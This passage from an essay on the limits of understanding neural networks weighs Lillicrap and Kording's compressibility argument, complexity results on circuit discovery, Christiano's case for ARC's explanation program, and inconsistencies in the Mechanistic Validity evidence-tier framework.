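An endpoint marked "not reached" may be reached later, or it may be unreachable. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), published five months after GPT-2 came out, makes the best-known argument that trained networks may never be understood. Lillicrap and Kording note that a program that builds and trains a network to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they knew felt they grasped how it worked. They conclude that, at least so far, a meaningful understanding has required a compact description, and they ask whether a trained network has one.

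Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has more than $10^{10^{48}}$ possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. Go players have long written instructional books, but any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. A rule that eliminated half of all possible games would hardly help, because halving the total would barely change the exponent.

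Lillicrap and Kording then argue that a network with broad abilities should be harder to compress than one that plays Go. Much of what people know consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People know something about roughly 30,000 categories of objects. Similarly, researchers who trained small networks to imitate large image-recognition networks couldn't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Printed at 500 to a page, those would fill 200 pages, and nobody who read them would understand how the network recognises a cat.

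Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains and networks can be described, as some people hope, the way physicists describe a gas, using a few quantities such as temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule. Gas molecules are interchangeable and retain little of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of everything since birth. A rough description might help with a simple function such as eye movement, but they don't expect one to reproduce the abilities of a whole brain in a complicated world.

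This is a strong argument, though not a proof, against one particular endpoint, a short explanation that a person can follow and that recovers nearly all of a capable model's performance. The researchers call their main claim about brains a conjecture, and they concede that people may one day understand a network trained on images, or that future AI systems may understand networks that people can't. Their argument also barely applies to the earlier columns of the table, since a short account of how a network closes quotation marks can exist even if there is no short account of everything it knows.

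A network can also use an understandable method to store incompressible knowledge. A phone book has no short description, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. If a language model stores facts in a uniform way, an explanation might describe the storage in a few pages and treat the facts as a long appendix. Lillicrap and Kording recommend a similar division, but theirs is between the architecture and learning rules, which they would explain, and the weights, which they would leave as unexplained data.

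Mathematicians have also asked how hard it is to find explanations that do exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made of MLP layers and defined a series of search problems. One of them is:

- Given a network, one input and a number $u$, find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that none exists.

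They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, because one runs it on the input. But unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can find such a circuit in every network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow. It is also hard to find a circuit close to the smallest size, for all five kinds of approximation they considered, or to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

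The problem gets harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a failure on any of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test dataset and then fail on other inputs.

These worst-case results show that any efficient search for small circuits would fail on some networks, but not that training produces such networks. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-design problems that are NP-complete in general, because the ones they meet in practice tend to have structure that makes them easier to solve. Trained networks might have such structure too, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs don't directly cover complete transformers, but they do apply to searches for circuits of neurons inside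 a transformer's MLP blocks.

They add that the findings "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and show that some easier versions of the problem are solvable. One of these asks for a circuit that gives the right output on an input and includes at least one neuron it can't do without. If removing every neuron changes the output, such a circuit can be found by removing neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output first changes. The neurons left just before that change form the circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused it is the one the circuit needs. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs. The circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods such as ACDC, which also removes components one by one, mostly find circuits of this kind.

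So the hardness results matter much more for some endpoints than for others. As He and colleagues point out, one example is enough to show that a circuit of a given size suffices, but showing that no smaller circuit does requires testing all the smaller ones. GPT-2 small's attention heads can form around $10^{28}$ sets of 25 or fewer. An endpoint that requires a faithful circuit can be reached in months, while one that requires proof that the circuit is the smallest could take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

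Paul Christiano makes the opposing case in *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he rejoined the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director. He admits that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated simple mathematics problems, but currently cannot work out that rate by analysing the model's computations. ARC's plan depends on two bets, and Christiano thinks one is much more likely to succeed than the other.

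The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and is surprised to find them collecting on one side of the table, or tries a search method expected to work 1% of the time and finds that it works 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. Many mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks it is "very likely" to be true of neural networks too, because they differ from other computations only in being far more complex.

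The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training now finds much more complicated ones automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find their explanations. Christiano thinks the chance of this is below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance overall of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

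The historical argument is weaker for networks than for billiard balls. Mathematicians mostly remember the puzzles somebody solved, and they chose many of those because they looked approachable. Nobody chose a large language model's behaviours for that reason. ARC's record, including the 432-weight network and the counterexample of December 2026, is also mixed. These are reasons to doubt the second bet more than the first, as Christiano does.

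Christiano could be right that good explanations exist even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that short ones don't. ARC's surprise accounting lets an explanation grow with the amount of optimisation in training, so for a large model it could be far too long for anyone to read. Whether it would fill the last column of the table depends on whether a human has to understand a full account. Adolfi and colleagues' results don't settle the second bet either, because they apply to methods that have to work on every network, while ARC expects to get help from watching how a particular network was trained.

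### Verdicts that come with a scope

The table covers whether people understand a model. A narrower question is how well the evidence supports one claim about it. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework last updated in May 2026, addresses this question for claims that some component of a network carries out some computation. The project's main pages don't name their authors. The framework's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers, each of which requires everything in the tiers before it. It rejects a single numerical score, on the grounds that a score like 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence has. The approach borrows from medicine, where reviewers grade evidence from very low to high and state what would change the grade.

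| Tier | What it adds | An example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and one measurement | Autoencoder features that nobody has tested by intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism harms the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size | The 26 heads in GPT-2 small |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough by itself, removing it mostly spares other behaviours, and the result holds up when repeated | None of the 13 case studies |
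| Triangulated | Methods that rely on different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size | Induction heads |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and someone has tested where the account stops working | The small modular-addition transformer |

A claim gets the tier of its weakest kind of evidence, so one with excellent experiments but an unreliable measurement stays in the lowest tier. Outside this sequence, a claim is *underdetermined* if the evidence fits two accounts about equally well, and *disconfirmed* if the evidence contradicts it. New findings can also move a claim down, which is the project's equivalent of revoking an end date.

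Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the 26 heads shows why a well-studied circuit remains in the second tier. The heads pass on necessity and sufficiency, though only under mean ablation. But nobody has systematically checked whether removing them also damages other abilities, such as making verbs agree with subjects. If it does, the heads may be general-purpose rather than a mechanism for picking out names. The 87% score also came without a margin of error. GPT-2 small had a "causally suggestive" circuit 45 months after release and, going by this case study, still has no "mechanistically supported" one after more than 93 months.

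The top tier applies only within a stated scope. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* gives the example of the one-layer modular-addition transformer, whose verdict doesn't extend to larger networks or other tasks. If someone finds an unexplained component inside the scope, or a numerical prediction fails, the claim drops to "triangulated".

Limiting the scope makes "understood" achievable, but it also gives people another way to shorten the lag. If an account has to be right about every input in its scope, removing inputs can only make the endpoint easier to reach, for the same reason that lowering $\theta$ does. In the extreme case, someone could declare a model fully understood on a single prompt. The project limits this by requiring researchers to state the scope, test cases just outside it and report coverage on representative inputs. It doesn't specify how wide a scope has to be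 for the result to be interesting. A full account of GPT-2 small, as in the table, would need a scope that covers everything the model does.

Mechanistic Validity doesn't apply its own rules consistently. Its *Case Studies* page puts the modular-addition network in the top tier because "every weight matrix" is explained. But until 2024, researchers treated the MLP block in networks of this kind partly as a black box, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* showed. Under the project's downgrade rule, the original 2023 explanation should not have kept the top verdict. The project's pages also place the copy-suppression head in two different tiers. *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has yet reached the top tier. Researchers trained the modular-addition network in order to explain it, so the delay before full understanding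 is zero according to *Case Studies*, while *The Five Validity Types* implies that the network is not yet fully understood and the delay is still growing.
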